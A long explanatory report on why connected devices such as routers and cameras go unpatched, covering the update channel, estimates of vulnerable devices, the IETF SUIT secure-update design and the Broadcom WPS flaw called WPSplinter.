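# Consumer IoT and embedded firmware without a working update channel

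## How device firmware is updated, and how the update channel fails

Home routers, security cameras, video recorders and TV boxes are small computers that run on firmware, the software stored in the device. Firmware contains mistakes, and some of them let a stranger on the internet take over the device. An update fixes these mistakes by replacing the firmware with a corrected version. Phones and laptops get updates routinely, but many cheap connected devices, part of what engineers call the Internet of Things (IoT), get none because a step is missing between the people who could write the fix and the device that needs it.

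The update channel is everything needed to get a fix onto a device. It has four parts: an author who writes the fix, a key to sign it, a server to deliver it, and an installer, which is code already on the device that checks the new firmware and puts it in place. The channel fails if any of these is missing, as when the vendor goes bankrupt or the device ships without an installer.

### How a router differs from a phone or a PC

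On a PC, the operating system and the applications update separately and often come from different companies. On small devices, one developer usually compiles all the software into a single file, the firmware image, according to *A Firmware Update Architecture for Internet of Things* (Moran, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2021), a document from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards. Repairing one faulty component then usually means building, testing and sending out the whole image again.

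Limited memory makes firmware updates riskier. If the power fails while a device is overwriting its only copy of the firmware, the device may never start again, which is known as bricking. Keeping two or three images in storage is safer because the device always has an older working one to fall back on. Tschofenig and Farrell (2017), in *Report from the Internet of Things Software Update (IoTSU) Workshop 2016*, list this among the features engineers at a Dublin meeting wanted in an update system, and note that the extra storage can be significant.

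The Dublin workshop counted home routers and set-top boxes among the stronger devices, able to run Linux and the more sophisticated update tools that come with it. Weak processors therefore explain less about update failures than one might expect, at least for routers.

Many IoT devices have no screen to prompt the owner as a PC can, so updates have to install themselves or depend on the owner remembering to check. Owners also keep these devices for a long time. Arizona State University's *Researchers race against routers and hackers*, a 2026 account of a study of routers and cameras, puts their working life at six, eight or even ten years, compared with a few years for a smartphone. Tschofenig and Farrell mention one faulty product, first distributed in 2003, that researchers could still detect online in significant numbers 13 years later.

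### Who makes the firmware

The brand on the box is usually the last of several companies to work on a device. *The Internet of Things Is Wildly Insecure* (Schneier, 2014) describes the chain, which starts with a chip maker such as Broadcom, Qualcomm or Marvell. The chip comes with a software development kit (SDK), the drivers and sample programs on which device makers build their firmware, typically with a version of Linux underneath. A contract manufacturer picks a chip on price and features and builds a router or a camera around it. The brand may add a user interface and a few features, checks that everything works, and ships it. Some brands add only their name. A white-label product is hardware and firmware made by one company and sold under other companies' brands, so one flaw can sit in devices that look unrelated. The seller at the end of the chain may be a shop or an internet provider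 that supplies routers to its subscribers.

Who can write a fix depends on where the flaw is. The chip maker can repair its own drivers, and often nobody else realistically can, because it supplies them as "binary blobs", compiled code without the source. The contract manufacturer can rebuild the image with newer versions of the open-source parts. The brand can repair whatever it added, but has to press its suppliers to fix the rest. Retailers can't write fixes. An internet provider can sometimes update its subscribers' routers remotely, though Schneier thought this rare.

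Schneier mainly blamed incentives. Margins on chips are thin, and by the time a flaw turns up, the chip maker and the contract manufacturer are both working on the next model. The software is often old before the device is sold. One survey he cites found that the software components in common home routers were four to five years older than the routers.

That essay is twelve years old, but later measurements are consistent with it. *Towards Characterizing IoT Software Update Practices* (Bradley and Barrera, 2022) cites a study of 122 firmware files in which vendors took months to ship a repaired version of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. One vendor took nearly 1,500 days. *AutoFirm* (2024) examined firmware from 37 manufacturers and traced thousands of known vulnerabilities to 349 reused libraries.

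### One fix, from author to device

The update channel worked for at least one brand after a recent Wi-Fi flaw was found. Black Duck, a software security firm, was sending deliberately malformed Wi-Fi traffic to ASUS routers when the network went down, and it stayed down until someone reset the router by hand. According to the trade news site SecurityWeek, a single crafted transmission is enough to disable the 5 GHz network, and an attacker can repeat it indefinitely. The faulty code was in Broadcom's chipset software, so Broadcom had to write the patch. It supplied the patch to the device makers that use the chipset, and ASUS released new firmware.

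What happens between a patch and a repaired router is fairly standard. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Your Firmware Has Arrived*, break it into steps:

1. The author builds a new image and a small file describing it (its version, the model it is for, a digital fingerprint of its contents), then signs them. Signing uses a private key that the author keeps secret. The device holds the matching public key, with which it can check the signature but can't produce one.
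2. The signed firmware goes onto a server. From there the server pushes it to the device, or the device checks regularly and downloads it, or the server notifies a person, who downloads the file and loads it onto the device by hand. The first two routes, over a network, are over-the-air updates.
3. The installer checks the signature, the fingerprint, the version number (an older version could bring old flaws back) and the model.
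4. The installer writes the image to permanent memory and restarts the device. A small program called the bootloader then starts the new firmware.

Wu and colleagues emphasize the installer's checks most. If those checks are sound, an attacker who has compromised the connection, or even the server, still can't install altered firmware on the device without the key.

As for the other brands, SecurityWeek could not say which of them use the affected chipset, let alone which have passed the patch on.

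### Six ways the channel fails

Some devices have **no installer** because the manufacturer never built one. For example, a factory might load a cheap sensor's firmware by cable and include no code for installing a new version. *CROSSCON* (2024), which describes a project to build open security software for connected devices, says it is very common to find devices in the field without a secure update system. That includes devices with insecure installers, so it is hard to tell from this claim how many have none.

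**Unsigned or manual updates.** Some devices can install updates but accept firmware from anyone, or need a person to start the update. Bradley and Barrera searched recorded traffic from 55 devices and found that a D-Link movement sensor, an Amcrest camera and a Wemo plug downloaded firmware over unencrypted connections, with no signature or even a checksum to catch accidental damage. Anyone able to interfere with the connection could have substituted their own firmware. The traffic comes from a 2019 dataset and those vendors may have improved since, but Wu and colleagues still found that weak checks were prevalent in the 12,000 firmware images they analysed. Where a device can't update itself, the government advice reviewed in *Easier Said Than Done* (2023) is to look for a notice in the device's app and, failing that, to check the manufacturer's website.

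**End of life.** An end-of-life device is one whose vendor has declared that it will get no more updates. WaterISAC, a security information centre for water utilities, explains the US government's term "end of support" in much the same way in *(TLP:CLEAR) CISA Releases BOD 26-02* (2026). The support period is the time for which the manufacturer commits to providing security updates. When it ends, the device usually keeps working, as WeLiveSecurity's *My IoT devices are no longer supported* explains, but every flaw found afterwards stays unfixed. Owners may see no warning, and vendors' own dates can mislead. Cisco's RV340, a small-business router, reached its "last date of support" on October 31, 2026, but Bissett (2026), in *Cisco's RV Routers Run Out*, points out that security fixes had stopped in 2022. Cisco has also said it will not fix a flaw in the older RV320 that attackers are already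 using.

**The vendor or its server may disappear.** Tschofenig and Farrell observe that some device makers are so small that their products may outlive them. Their example is Little Printer, a connected printer that outlived its maker, Berg, because the code was released and volunteers took over support. They warn against expecting this every time, since publishing source code doesn't oblige anyone to maintain it.

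An update channel can fail when the chip maker has a fix but the device brand never ships it. *One Parser, Two Bugs, Many Routers* (Kaiser, 2026) describes a flaw in Broadcom's Wi-Fi software for which Broadcom quietly released an incomplete patch in 2018. On October 15, 2026, the affected routers of three Belgian internet providers still lacked that patch. Broadcom refused to assign a CVE, the public identifier for a known vulnerability, and Kaiser thinks the silence is probably why so many manufacturers did not patch. Kaiser also took the case to CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates vulnerability handling, which closed it the same day because Broadcom has the authority to issue its own CVEs and was unwilling to.

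Devices can go unpatched even while their vendors still support them. The security firm NetRise examined 24 network devices vulnerable to Pixie Dust, a 2014 attack that recovers a router's Wi-Fi setup PIN in a second or two. SecurityWeek reports that only four had received a patch, and many of those fixes came nine or ten years late. Of the other 20, seven had reached end of life and 13 were still supported.

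Sometimes an update is available but the owner never installs it, often because they don't know it exists. Some owners refuse updates deliberately, sometimes with good reason. In March 2016, HP released a printer update that disabled features its customers liked, and Tschofenig and Farrell cite it as the kind of experience that makes people decline the next update.

A device can have several of these problems at once. For example, a product with unsigned, manual updates may also be past end of life.

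### Which failures someone could still reverse

| Failure | What is missing | Who could still reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| No installer | The installer | The manufacturer, by replacing the device; perhaps a skilled owner with a cable |
| Unsigned or manual updates | A signature check, or automatic delivery | The vendor, by sending out a better installer |
| End of life | An author willing to continue | The vendor, at any time |
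| Vendor or server gone | The author and the server, often the key too | A buyer of the business, or volunteers, if they get the code and any key the device requires |
| Fix stuck upstream | The handover from chip maker to brand | The chip maker, the contract manufacturer or the brand |
| Fix not installed | Someone to start the installation | The owner; the vendor, if it can switch on automatic updates; sometimes the internet provider |

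End of life is technically among the easiest of these failures to undo, because the vendor has chosen to stop issuing updates but normally still has the code, the key and a server. Vendors sometimes issue fixes even after support ends. *Exploited & Unpatchable*, a 2026 list of flaws under attack in end-of-life software, started from about 98 candidate cases and excluded roughly 88% of them, most often because the vendor had quietly fixed the unsupported version. That list covers software in general, and a maker of cheap cameras with no paying support customers has less reason to issue such fixes.

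A fix stuck upstream can still reach devices as long as the companies involved are willing to work on the product. Broadcom told Kaiser that makers of affected devices should contact it. But Kaiser considers the flaw permanent in routers that run Broadcom's older eCos system, because Broadcom responded by recommending that manufacturers move to different software.

When a vendor disappears, the signature check that every secure design needs also prevents others from taking over its updates. Giving them the private key would solve this, but Tschofenig and Farrell warn that it could create security problems for devices already in use, since whoever holds the key can sign firmware that those devices will accept. One option they raise is escrow, which must be arranged in advance and sets aside the source code for the community in case the company fails. Devices that accept unsigned updates are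 easier to rescue because volunteers can install new firmware the same way an attacker could.

If owners have to update a device manually, the vendor can write firmware that turns on automatic updates, but owners have to install that firmware manually too, so it reaches only those who were already installing updates.

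## How many devices run old firmware

No one has counted all the devices running old firmware. Researchers estimate the number by scanning the internet, scanning from inside homes, examining the firmware that vendors publish, or asking owners. Each method misses a different group of devices still in use.

A device can be running firmware with a known flaw because no fix exists, or because a fix exists and the device hasn't installed it. Automatic updates help only in the second case. Most published figures count both cases together.

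### Devices with no fix to install

*Responsible Disclosure is a Two-Way Street* (Tay, Nath and colleagues, 2026) tested 3,569 firmware images for 566 router and camera models from eight vendors. Each image ran in an emulator, software that imitates the device's hardware, and was attacked with 54 scripts that exploit known flaws. At least one exploit worked on 312 of the models. An exploit worked on 181 models even with the latest firmware installed, although nobody had publicly listed those models as affected.

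The team then looked for the same models on ZoomEye, a search engine for internet-connected devices, once a week for four weeks in April and May 2025. They found about 1.04 million units, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.84 to 1.24 million. This count doesn't require knowing which version each unit runs, but it assumes that older versions are vulnerable if the latest one is. That could be wrong where a later release introduced the flaw.

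A wider count included 290 models with an undisclosed flaw in at least one firmware version and came to 1.71 million units. The extra 670,000 or so units are models whose latest firmware either resisted the exploit or could not be tested. Some of those models probably have a fix, but ZoomEye can't show which units have it installed.

Of the vulnerable units, 1.88 million are past end of life and about 60,800 are still supported. However, 139 of the models were still supported when a working exploit became public, and 109 of those have never had a fix or a warning. Those 109 models account for about 850,000 live units, so longer support would not have been enough unless vendors also checked their other models for the same flaw.

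The estimate has errors in both directions. Tay and colleagues checked 60 of their 422 undisclosed combinations of model and exploit by hand and found 13 false positives, although nine of those were crashes caused by some other flaw. The results also depend on which exploits the team had. The team found none of the 34 TP-Link models vulnerable, but only two of its 54 exploits were for TP-Link devices, compared with 17 for D-Link. The biggest gap is that ZoomEye can't reach most home devices, and the researchers think their count is probably far too low.

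### Reading versions from the internet

Some devices include their model, and occasionally their firmware version, in the text they return to anyone who connects. Frank Ebbers used six years of such scan data, from October 2015 to November 2021, to estimate how old installed firmware is. *Smart speakers, wearables and sensors*, a summary from Fraunhofer ISI, the German research institute where Ebbers did the work, gives the total as 52 billion devices, which must include many repeat scans of the same devices. Only 175 million, about one in 300, returned information that Ebbers could analyse. At the end of 2021, the firmware was 689 days old in Germany and 930 days old across the EU.

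Those ages don't show how many devices are missing a patch. If a vendor stopped releasing firmware in 2019, a careful owner who installed everything would still have two-year-old firmware in 2021. Devices that reveal their version may also differ from those that don't. Vendors that hide version numbers might be more careful about patching too, in which case the data would overstate the problem. Matching newer scan results to firmware versions remains hard to do reliably, according to *A Scan-Based Analysis of Internet-Exposed IoT Devices Using Shodan Data* (2026).

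Searching for the model alone is easier and gives much larger numbers. *TORCHLIGHT* (2025), a study of attacks on connected devices, searched for text that identifies vulnerable products and found about 12.71 million units exposed to the internet, including 6,000 Netgear DG834Gv5 routers, a model whose vulnerable firmware dates from 2011. The full count is about twelve times the 1.04 million reported by Tay and colleagues, but it covers different products and flaws, and a search by model name also counts patched units.

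A scan that adds up results over several weeks can also count one router more than once, because internet providers often give a home a new IP address. The 1.04 million figure is an average of weekly counts, which reduces this error but doesn't remove duplicates already in the search engine's records.

### Scanning from inside the home

<br>

A home router normally shares one public address among all the devices in the house and blocks unsolicited incoming connections. Internet scans therefore miss a camera or television behind the router, and often the router itself.

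Kumar, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *All Things Considered*, used data from Avast, an antivirus company whose software lets customers scan their own networks. The dataset covers 83 million devices in 15.5 million homes, scanned in December 2018. The software tried about 200 common passwords and checked for around 50 known flaws. The researchers also compared these results with an internet-wide scan for a single day in January 2019, to limit the effect of changing IP addresses.

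Only 3.4% of routers exposed their web interface to the internet. Of these, 51.2% had a known weakness, compared with 25.8% of the rest. At these rates, an internet scan for a group of 1,000 routers could reach 34 and would find about 17 with a known weakness. It would miss about 249 others, more than 90% of all those with a known weakness.

Multiplying the 2025 ZoomEye figures by the same ratio would be a mistake because the home data is eight years old and its definition of "weakness" includes a guessable password, which is unrelated to firmware age. The sample also consists of Windows users with antivirus software. Kumar and colleagues note that this software warns users about the problems it finds, so some may have fixed their devices before the scan included in the data.

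Researchers can also look for outdated software by examining the traffic that devices send. *Software Update Practices on Smart Home IoT Devices* (2022) analyzed unencrypted web requests recorded in real homes, which often include the name and version of the program making the request. Many devices appeared to be using outdated components. This method reveals the version of one component rather than of the whole firmware. It also fails when a device encrypts its traffic, so better-designed devices are the most likely to be missing from the sample.

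When a device is very old, its model name can be enough to identify its firmware as old. *Am I Infected?* (2025), an account of a Japanese service that checks people's home networks, identified 106 models among users with a risky device. Of these, 42 were past the end of support and had been on sale between 2007 and 2016. People who use a diagnostic service are presumably more careful than average. Users who learned that a device was out of support dealt with it at a high rate, but few of those with Telnet, an insecure remote login service, did anything about it.

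### Examining what vendors publish

A vendor's latest firmware image shows how up to date a device can be if its owner installs every update. In Germany, vom Dorp and Helmke (2022) downloaded the latest firmware for 122 routers from seven vendors on March 31, 2022, for *Home Router Security Report 2022*. Of these routers, 27 had not received an update in the previous year, and the oldest firmware was just under three years old.

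That was an improvement on the 2020 round, when 46 of 127 routers had gone a year without a security update and one had gone more than five years, according to Fraunhofer FKIE's *Significant security flaws detected in Home Routers*. Part of the improvement may only reflect vendors getting better at removing end-of-life models from their websites.

Price doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. One router selling for under €30 had received an update six days before the download. The differences between vendors were much larger. At five of them, at least half the routers had been updated within the previous 127 days, while at the other two the median time since the last update was over 500 days.

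Recently released firmware can still contain old software. The researchers could unpack 109 of the images, and more than 70% of the Linux kernels (the core of the operating system) in them were versions that Linux developers no longer maintain. They matched kernel versions against public lists of flaws, but a match only suggests that a router is vulnerable, because the flaw may be in a part of the kernel that the router doesn't use.

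This method does not measure which firmware version people have installed, and the sample leans towards better-maintained products. Vom Dorp and Helmke excluded end-of-life models. They also left out routers supplied by internet providers, and those made by Huawei and Lancom, because they could not get usable firmware. *AutoFirm* likewise could not download firmware from 16 of the 37 manufacturers it considered.

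### Asking owners

In a 2025 UK survey for the comparison site Broadband Genie, 84% of respondents said they had never updated their router's firmware, according to Insurance Business' *Brokers urged to address router security gaps in UK homes*. This figure doesn't measure how many routers are out of date, because someone whose provider updates their router automatically can truthfully say they have never updated it. ISPreview's *Survey Claims Half of UK Broadband Users Leave Routers Open to Cyberattack* (2025) advises taking the survey of 3,242 people with "a sizeable pinch of salt", partly because most UK households get their router from their provider.

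The same applies in the US, where 71% of internet households told the market research firm Parks Associates that their router came from their provider (Easterday, 2025, *ISPs Now Main Source for Home Routers*). It is unclear how many of those providers install updates promptly. The three Belgian providers described earlier were still missing a 2018 patch in October 2026.

Surveys can also make owners look more careful than they are. Ye, de Carné de Carnavalet and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Home Router Configuration Habits & Attitudes*, surveyed 392 people, mostly in China, and showed them a router's update prompt. Among those who said they always update when notified, 32% of Chinese-language respondents and 22% of English-language respondents said they would cancel or close the prompt. These answers were still about a hypothetical prompt, not observed behavior. The survey also spread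 through the researchers' own contacts, and about 42% of respondents had an IT background, so the general public may well do worse.

### How much automatic updates would change

With automatic updates, an owner doesn't have to notice and accept a prompt. *Who Patches the Lightning Network?* (2026), a study of a payment network, summarises older research in which automatic updates were the main influence on how fast users' software was patched, and cites other work in which the vendor's speed mattered more than the user's. By contrast, more than two thirds of servers affected by flaws in the OpenSSL encryption library in 2002 were still vulnerable two weeks after the flaws were announced. None of this research measured home routers, but there is little reason to expect router owners to be quicker than people who run servers.

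Automatic installation does not help devices that have no fix. It could have repaired at most 670,000 (39%) of the 1.71 million units with undisclosed flaws, those whose latest firmware was not confirmed vulnerable. The true share is lower if some owners had already updated or if some of the untested firmware is vulnerable. The German results point to a similar limit, because a router that promptly installs a new image still runs an unmaintained kernel if the image contains one.

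### Illustration: how long vulnerable devices stay in use

Suppose a vendor has stopped selling a router, every unit has the same flaw, and none ever gets a patch. Owners retire the routers at a constant rate, with a mean life of six years. These are assumptions chosen to show the arithmetic.

The share still in use after *t* years is e^(−t/6). Half remain after 6 × ln 2, or about 4.2 years.

Now suppose owners also patch the remaining vulnerable units at a rate of 10% a year. The two rates add up to 1/6 + 1/10, or about 0.27 a year, and the time for the vulnerable population to halve falls to 2.6 years. In a third case, automatic updates repair 80% of units almost at once and nobody patches the other 20%.

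| Years after the flaw becomes known | No patching | Owners patch at 10% a year | Automatic updates on 80% of units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 77% | 17% |
| 5 | 43% | 26% | 9% |
| 10 | 19% | 7% | 4% |

*Share of the original units that are still in use and still vulnerable.*

Automatic updates make most of their difference in the first year, when slow manual patching has barely begun. After that, the devices they missed disappear only as people throw them away. A falling count in an internet scan is weak evidence of patching, because the number of vulnerable routers halves in about four years even if nobody patches any, as the first column shows.

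A constant retirement rate is a simplification, since a ten-year-old router is probably more likely to break than a new one, but the mean life matters more. Speed tests give a rough idea of how slowly people replace equipment. TechRadar's *Millions at risk* reports that 33.2% of Wi-Fi samples collected worldwide by Ookla, which runs the Speedtest service, still used Wi-Fi 4, a standard from 2009. Some of those samples may come from old phones connected to newer routers. In the US, only about 7% used Wi-Fi 4 or older, according to TelecomLead's *FCC Router Rules Shake U.S. Market*, so one mean life is unlikely to fit every country.

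Other products last far longer. Bradley and Barrera suggest a smart thermostat may run for decades. With a mean life of 20 years and no patching, half the vulnerable units would still be in use after almost 14 years.

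## The IETF design for secure updates on small devices

A manufacturer that wants to fix its devices over a network can base its update system on SUIT (Software Updates for Internet of Things), a public design the IETF has been working on since 2017. SUIT covers the signed update and the installer that checks it. The vendor still has to write the fixes and run the server.

*IETF protocol suite for the Internet of Things* (2020) gives Mirai, a botnet of cameras and routers, as one reason for starting work on SUIT. According to the survey, SUIT targets devices with 10 KiB of RAM (working memory) and 100 KiB of flash (permanent memory that holds the firmware). Routers have far more of both, but they could also use the design, and the software that installs their updates needs the same checks.

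Three documents make up the core of SUIT. In 2021, Moran, Tschofenig and colleagues published the architecture, which sets out who does what, as RFC 9019 in the IETF's document series. *A Manifest Information Model for Firmware Updates* (RFC 9124) followed in 2022 and matches each threat to the information a device needs to defend against it. The manifest specification defines the exact file format.

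That last document is still unpublished. The IESG, the IETF's steering group, has approved it as a proposed standard, and it entered the publication queue on February 25, 2025, according to the RFC Editor's *cluster info*. It can't leave the queue until a companion draft on update management is ready. The IETF's *Software Updates for Internet of Things (suit)* shows that in early September 2026 the document had been in the queue for 554 days and the IESG was still evaluating the companion draft. Developers are already using the format. In *Minor comments on draft-suit-manifest-34*, a mailing-list thread from March 2026, Tschofenig thanks one of them for another program that reads manifests.

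### What the manifest contains

The manifest is the small signed file that comes with each firmware image. *CBOR-based SUIT Manifest* (Moran, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a short script of tests to pass and actions to carry out. Its sample manifest for downloading and installing a 34,768-byte image is 272 bytes, including the signature.

| Field | What it holds | What it protects against |
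|---|---|---|
| Vendor and class identifiers | Codes for the company and for the group of devices that can run the image | Genuine firmware for the wrong device, which could stop it working |
| Sequence number | A number that rises with each release | An attacker resending an old, genuine version with a known flaw |
| Image digest and size | A 32-byte fingerprint of the image, and its length | An altered or damaged image |
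| Install steps | Where to fetch the image, where to store it and what to check afterwards | An attacker redirecting the download or having it written to the wrong place |
| Signature | Proof that the holder of the private key approved everything above | Forged firmware |

The signature covers the manifest, which contains a digest of the image. Changing one byte of the image changes its digest, and changing the digest in the manifest invalidates the signature. This is why the sample manifest can list an unencrypted web address for the image.

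The class identifier could help with white-label products, which one company makes and another sells under its own name. In an example in RFC 9124, such a device matches identifiers for both companies, so the original manufacturer could address one fix to every brand's version. However, the identifiers don't prove who sent an update, so this works only if the device has the manufacturer's public key. If the brand installed only its own key, the brand still has to sign the fix.

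A class can also be too broad. Two hardware revisions sold under one model name may need different firmware, so the recommended identifier includes as much detail as compatibility requires, down to the chip's batch number.

### An update, step by step

1. The author builds the image and signs its manifest. The private key should be somewhere that networked machines can't reach. Locking it in secure hardware attached to an online server is not enough, because an intruder on the server could still ask the hardware to sign things.
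2. The device downloads the manifest and checks the signature before reading anything else. Otherwise an attacker could send a malformed manifest to exploit a bug in the code that reads it.
3. The device compares the sequence number with the one it has stored and rejects anything lower. It also checks the vendor and class. Doing this before the main download saves battery power if the update is unsuitable.
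4. The device downloads the image into a spare slot, an area of flash that the running firmware doesn't use, and checks the digest. If the power fails here, the old firmware is still intact.
5. The device restarts. The bootloader checks the signature and digest again, in case someone changed the image after step 4. It then starts the new firmware.
6. If the new firmware works, the device keeps it. If it crashes or hangs, the bootloader goes back to the old version.

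Manufacturers have to work out most of step 6 themselves. Moran and colleagues list crashes and watchdog timeouts among the reasons for a device to abandon a version (a watchdog is a timer that restarts the device if the software stops responding), but they don't specify a recovery policy. One sensible rule is to confirm the new firmware only after it has contacted the update server. Otherwise, a version that starts normally but can't connect would become permanent, with no way to receive a repair.

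Falling back to an old version also conflicts with the sequence number, which is meant to block old versions. If the device raises its stored number as soon as it installs an update, the bootloader should then reject the backup. The device can avoid this by waiting to raise the number until the new firmware is confirmed, but an attacker who can crash the new firmware during its trial could then force the device back to the vulnerable version. Moran and colleagues accept that for some systems it is better not to start than to fall back.

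The sequence number is less useful for a device that has been offline for a long time. Suppose a camera last updated in 2022 comes back online, and an attacker sends it the vendor's genuine 2024 firmware, which has a known flaw. The camera accepts the firmware because its sequence number is higher than the installed version's. An expiry date in the manifest would prevent this if the camera had a trustworthy clock. Expiry dates are optional, and their format is in the companion draft that is holding up publication.

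### Two slots, one slot, or only the changes

The spare slot takes up a lot of flash. On a chip with 1,024 kB of flash, for example, a 64 kB bootloader and two 448 kB slots use 960 kB, which leaves 64 kB for settings, the manifest and a record of installation progress. The firmware can't be larger than 448 kB, less than half the chip's flash.

| Layout | Largest firmware image | What happens after a failed update |
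|---|---|---|
| Two equal slots | 448 kB | The device restarts the old firmware |
| One slot and a 64 kB recovery image | 832 kB | The recovery image downloads the firmware again |
| One slot only | 896 kB | The bootloader downloads the firmware again, or someone loads it by cable |

*Each layout keeps 64 kB for the bootloader and 64 kB for settings and records.*

The record of progress matters because many small chips can only run firmware from a fixed place in flash. To run an image stored in the spare slot, the bootloader has to swap it with the current one, and the power may fail halfway through. The manifest draft requires that a device be able to resume or repeat an interrupted installation, and recording completed steps is one way to do that. Alternatively, the firmware author can build a separate image for each slot. The sample manifest for this is 396 bytes because it has to carry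 two digests, two sizes and two download addresses.

With a single slot, the firmware can be twice as large as with two, but the device is out of service while it downloads a replacement, and the bootloader needs its own networking code. A recovery image is a compromise that contains only enough software to fetch an update.

*Quantum-Resistant Security for Software Updates on Low-power Networked Embedded Devices* (Banegas, Zandberg et al., 2021) reports measurements of SUIT on a board with 1 MB of flash, about the size in this example. The board ran RIOT, an open-source operating system for small devices. The complete firmware took 52.5 kB of flash and 16.3 kB of RAM, so a 64 kB recovery image looks feasible on a device with a simple low-power radio. A Wi-Fi device would probably need a larger one.

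The same firmware would not fit on the smallest devices that SUIT is meant for, which have about 100 KiB of flash and 10 KiB of RAM. Two copies need 105 kB of flash, which is over the limit even without a bootloader, and the firmware needs well over 10 KiB of RAM. A more compact implementation might fit, but a device that small has little room for a backup.

A vendor can shorten the download by sending only the differences between the old and new images. Banegas and colleagues estimate that sending 50 kB over a typical low-power radio link takes 30 seconds to a minute. At that speed, a full 448 kB image takes about 4.5 to 9 minutes, while a 20 kB file of differences takes 12 to 24 seconds.

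Sending only the differences doesn't remove the need for a spare slot, because the device still has to build the new image somewhere. It could overwrite the old image piece by piece, but then a power failure would leave a mixture of the two unless the device has recorded its progress. The differences also apply to only one earlier version. RFC 9124 requires the author to include that version's digest, because applying the changes to any other image would probably produce firmware that doesn't run. A vendor whose customers are on ten different versions needs ten files, or has to send some customers the full image.

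Checking a signature adds little overhead by comparison. On the same board, it took 40 milliseconds with Ed25519, a widely used signature scheme. A smaller version of the code saved almost 9 kB of flash but took nearly two seconds. The manifest and signature together were 483 bytes, less than 1% of the firmware's size.

Banegas and colleagues did not measure energy directly, but it can be roughly estimated. *Firmware over-the-air programming techniques for IoT networks* (2020) reports that transmitting one bit can take about as much energy as running 1,000 instructions. The faster signature check took about 2.6 million processor clock ticks. If one tick is roughly one instruction, the check uses about as much energy as sending 325 bytes. Battery life is therefore a poor reason to leave out signatures, at least on a chip like this one, where the spare slot is much harder to accommodate than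 the signature check.

### How many keys to trust

In the simplest SUIT arrangement, one key signs every update. The Update Framework (TUF), an older design for distributing software, uses several keys. The vendor uses one to approve the files, another to approve the list of current versions, and a third to regularly sign a short-lived statement that the list is up to date. A root key lets the vendor name the other keys and replace them. The vendor can also require several signatures for one job, such as three out of five, so that a single stolen key is not enough to forge an approval.

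TUF's drawback is that devices have more files to download and more signatures to check. *ASSURED* (2018) adapted TUF for small devices by moving the heavy calculations to more powerful machines, and its two prototypes added very little overhead on the devices.

SUIT can also divide trust among several keys. A manifest can carry several signatures, and a manufacturer can program a device to require one from the firmware's author and another from the device's operator. RFC 9124 also recommends reserving the device's permanent key, its trust anchor, for approving other keys that do the everyday signing. But the manifest specification leaves the format for these approvals to a separate draft, and a manufacturer could follow the specification and still depend on a single key.

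### When the vendor loses the key or stops using it

If an attacker steals the everyday signing key, the vendor can use the trust anchor to approve a new one. Devices that haven't received notice of the change may still accept the stolen key, and so may devices that rely on expiry dates but have a faulty clock. If the trust anchor leaks, devices can't distinguish the vendor's updates from the attacker's. The attacker could also sign firmware with the highest possible sequence number, and the bootloader would then reject every later fix from the vendor as too old.

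Losing a key doesn't let anyone install malicious firmware, but if the key was the trust anchor and the vendor had approved no other, nobody can install a fix. The vendor can guard against this by putting a second public key on the device at the factory and storing the matching private key separately from the first.

SUIT helps least when a vendor stops signing updates, since the installer still rejects firmware from anyone else. For this case, RFC 9124 recommends giving the last version no expiry date, so that devices don't come to treat their only firmware as invalid. Requiring the operator's signature doesn't help, because it lets the operator block an update but not write one. Continued updates depend on something outside the design, such as a legal duty on the manufacturer under the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, or replacement firmware with its own update service, as OpenWrt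 provides for some routers.

### When the signature algorithm is out of date

A large enough quantum computer could work out the private key from the public key in the signature schemes that most devices use today. Every device that relied on such a scheme would then be as vulnerable as if its vendor's key had leaked.

Some bootloaders are in read-only memory, where nobody can change the signature algorithm. Even a bootloader in rewritable flash is rarely updated, because a failed update can brick the device. RFC 9019 therefore recommends quantum-resistant signatures for any bootloader that can't change. In 2021, its worst-case estimate was that quantum computers could extract keys by about 2030. If routers last six years on average, as in the earlier illustration, about half of those sold in late 2026 will still be in use at the end of 2030.

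Banegas and colleagues compared three quantum-resistant schemes with Ed25519 on the same board.

| Scheme | Signature size | Time to check | RAM needed to check | Code size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ed25519 | 64 bytes | 40 ms | 1.9 kB | 13.9 kB |
| Falcon | 666 bytes | 15 ms | 4.7 kB | 57.6 kB |
| Dilithium | 2,420 bytes | 53 ms | 36.1 kB | 11.7 kB |
| LMS | 4,756 bytes | 123 ms | 1.6 kB | 12.9 kB |

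They preferred LMS when the update has to include the signature code, partly because Falcon's code is so large. That comparison seems unfair because Falcon's 57.6 kB includes the code for creating signatures, which a device that only checks updates doesn't need. On another board, with only the checking code installed, Falcon took 11.1 kB. LMS still needs the least RAM, and Banegas and colleagues consider it the safest choice because cryptographers have studied the mathematics behind it for longer. These tests used versions from before the final US standards for quantum-resistant signatures, but they suggest that a new device with 1 MB of flash can accommodate the change.

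Devices already in use are harder to protect. A manifest can carry both an old and a new signature, so a vendor can serve both generations with one update. This doesn't make the older devices any safer, because they still check only the old signature, which an attacker could forge. If the algorithm that checks signatures is in replaceable firmware, the vendor can send a new algorithm in an update signed with the old one, but it has to do so before attackers can break the old scheme. A device that has already reached end of life will probably never get that update.

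## WPSplinter and Xiongmai: one flaw under many brand names

When several vendors have built on the same faulty code, each has to find out that it uses the code, then make, sign and deliver its own update. The Broadcom Wi-Fi flaw mentioned earlier shows how hard this is, even when the chip maker is still in business and has known about the fault for years.

### WPSplinter: a flaw in Broadcom's Wi-Fi code

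Quentin Kaiser, a Belgian security researcher, presented the flaw on October 16, 2026 at Hexacon, a security conference in Paris. He named it WPSplinter only because it had no CVE, according to TechSpot's *Millions of routers can be hijacked over Wi-Fi* (2026). The faulty code has been in Broadcom's SDK since at least 2010. Kaiser found the flaw in less than a week using AI models and thinks it would have taken months without them.

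The code handles Wi-Fi Protected Setup (WPS), a feature that lets a device join a network without anyone typing the password. A setup message can arrive in several pieces, and Broadcom's code doesn't properly check their size when reassembling them. An attacker within radio range can use this to read the router's memory or take full control of it. Lazzaroni explains in *Un pirate peut prendre le contrôle de votre Livebox ou box SFR* (2026) that the attack happens before the router checks a password, so a stronger one doesn't help. Turning off WPS may not help either, because the vulnerable code might keep running.

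Kaiser demonstrated the attack on two routers that Belgian internet providers supply to customers. He retrieved the Wi-Fi password of Orange Belgium's router and used it to join the network. He also opened a remote command line on Proximus's router that worked entirely over Wi-Fi.

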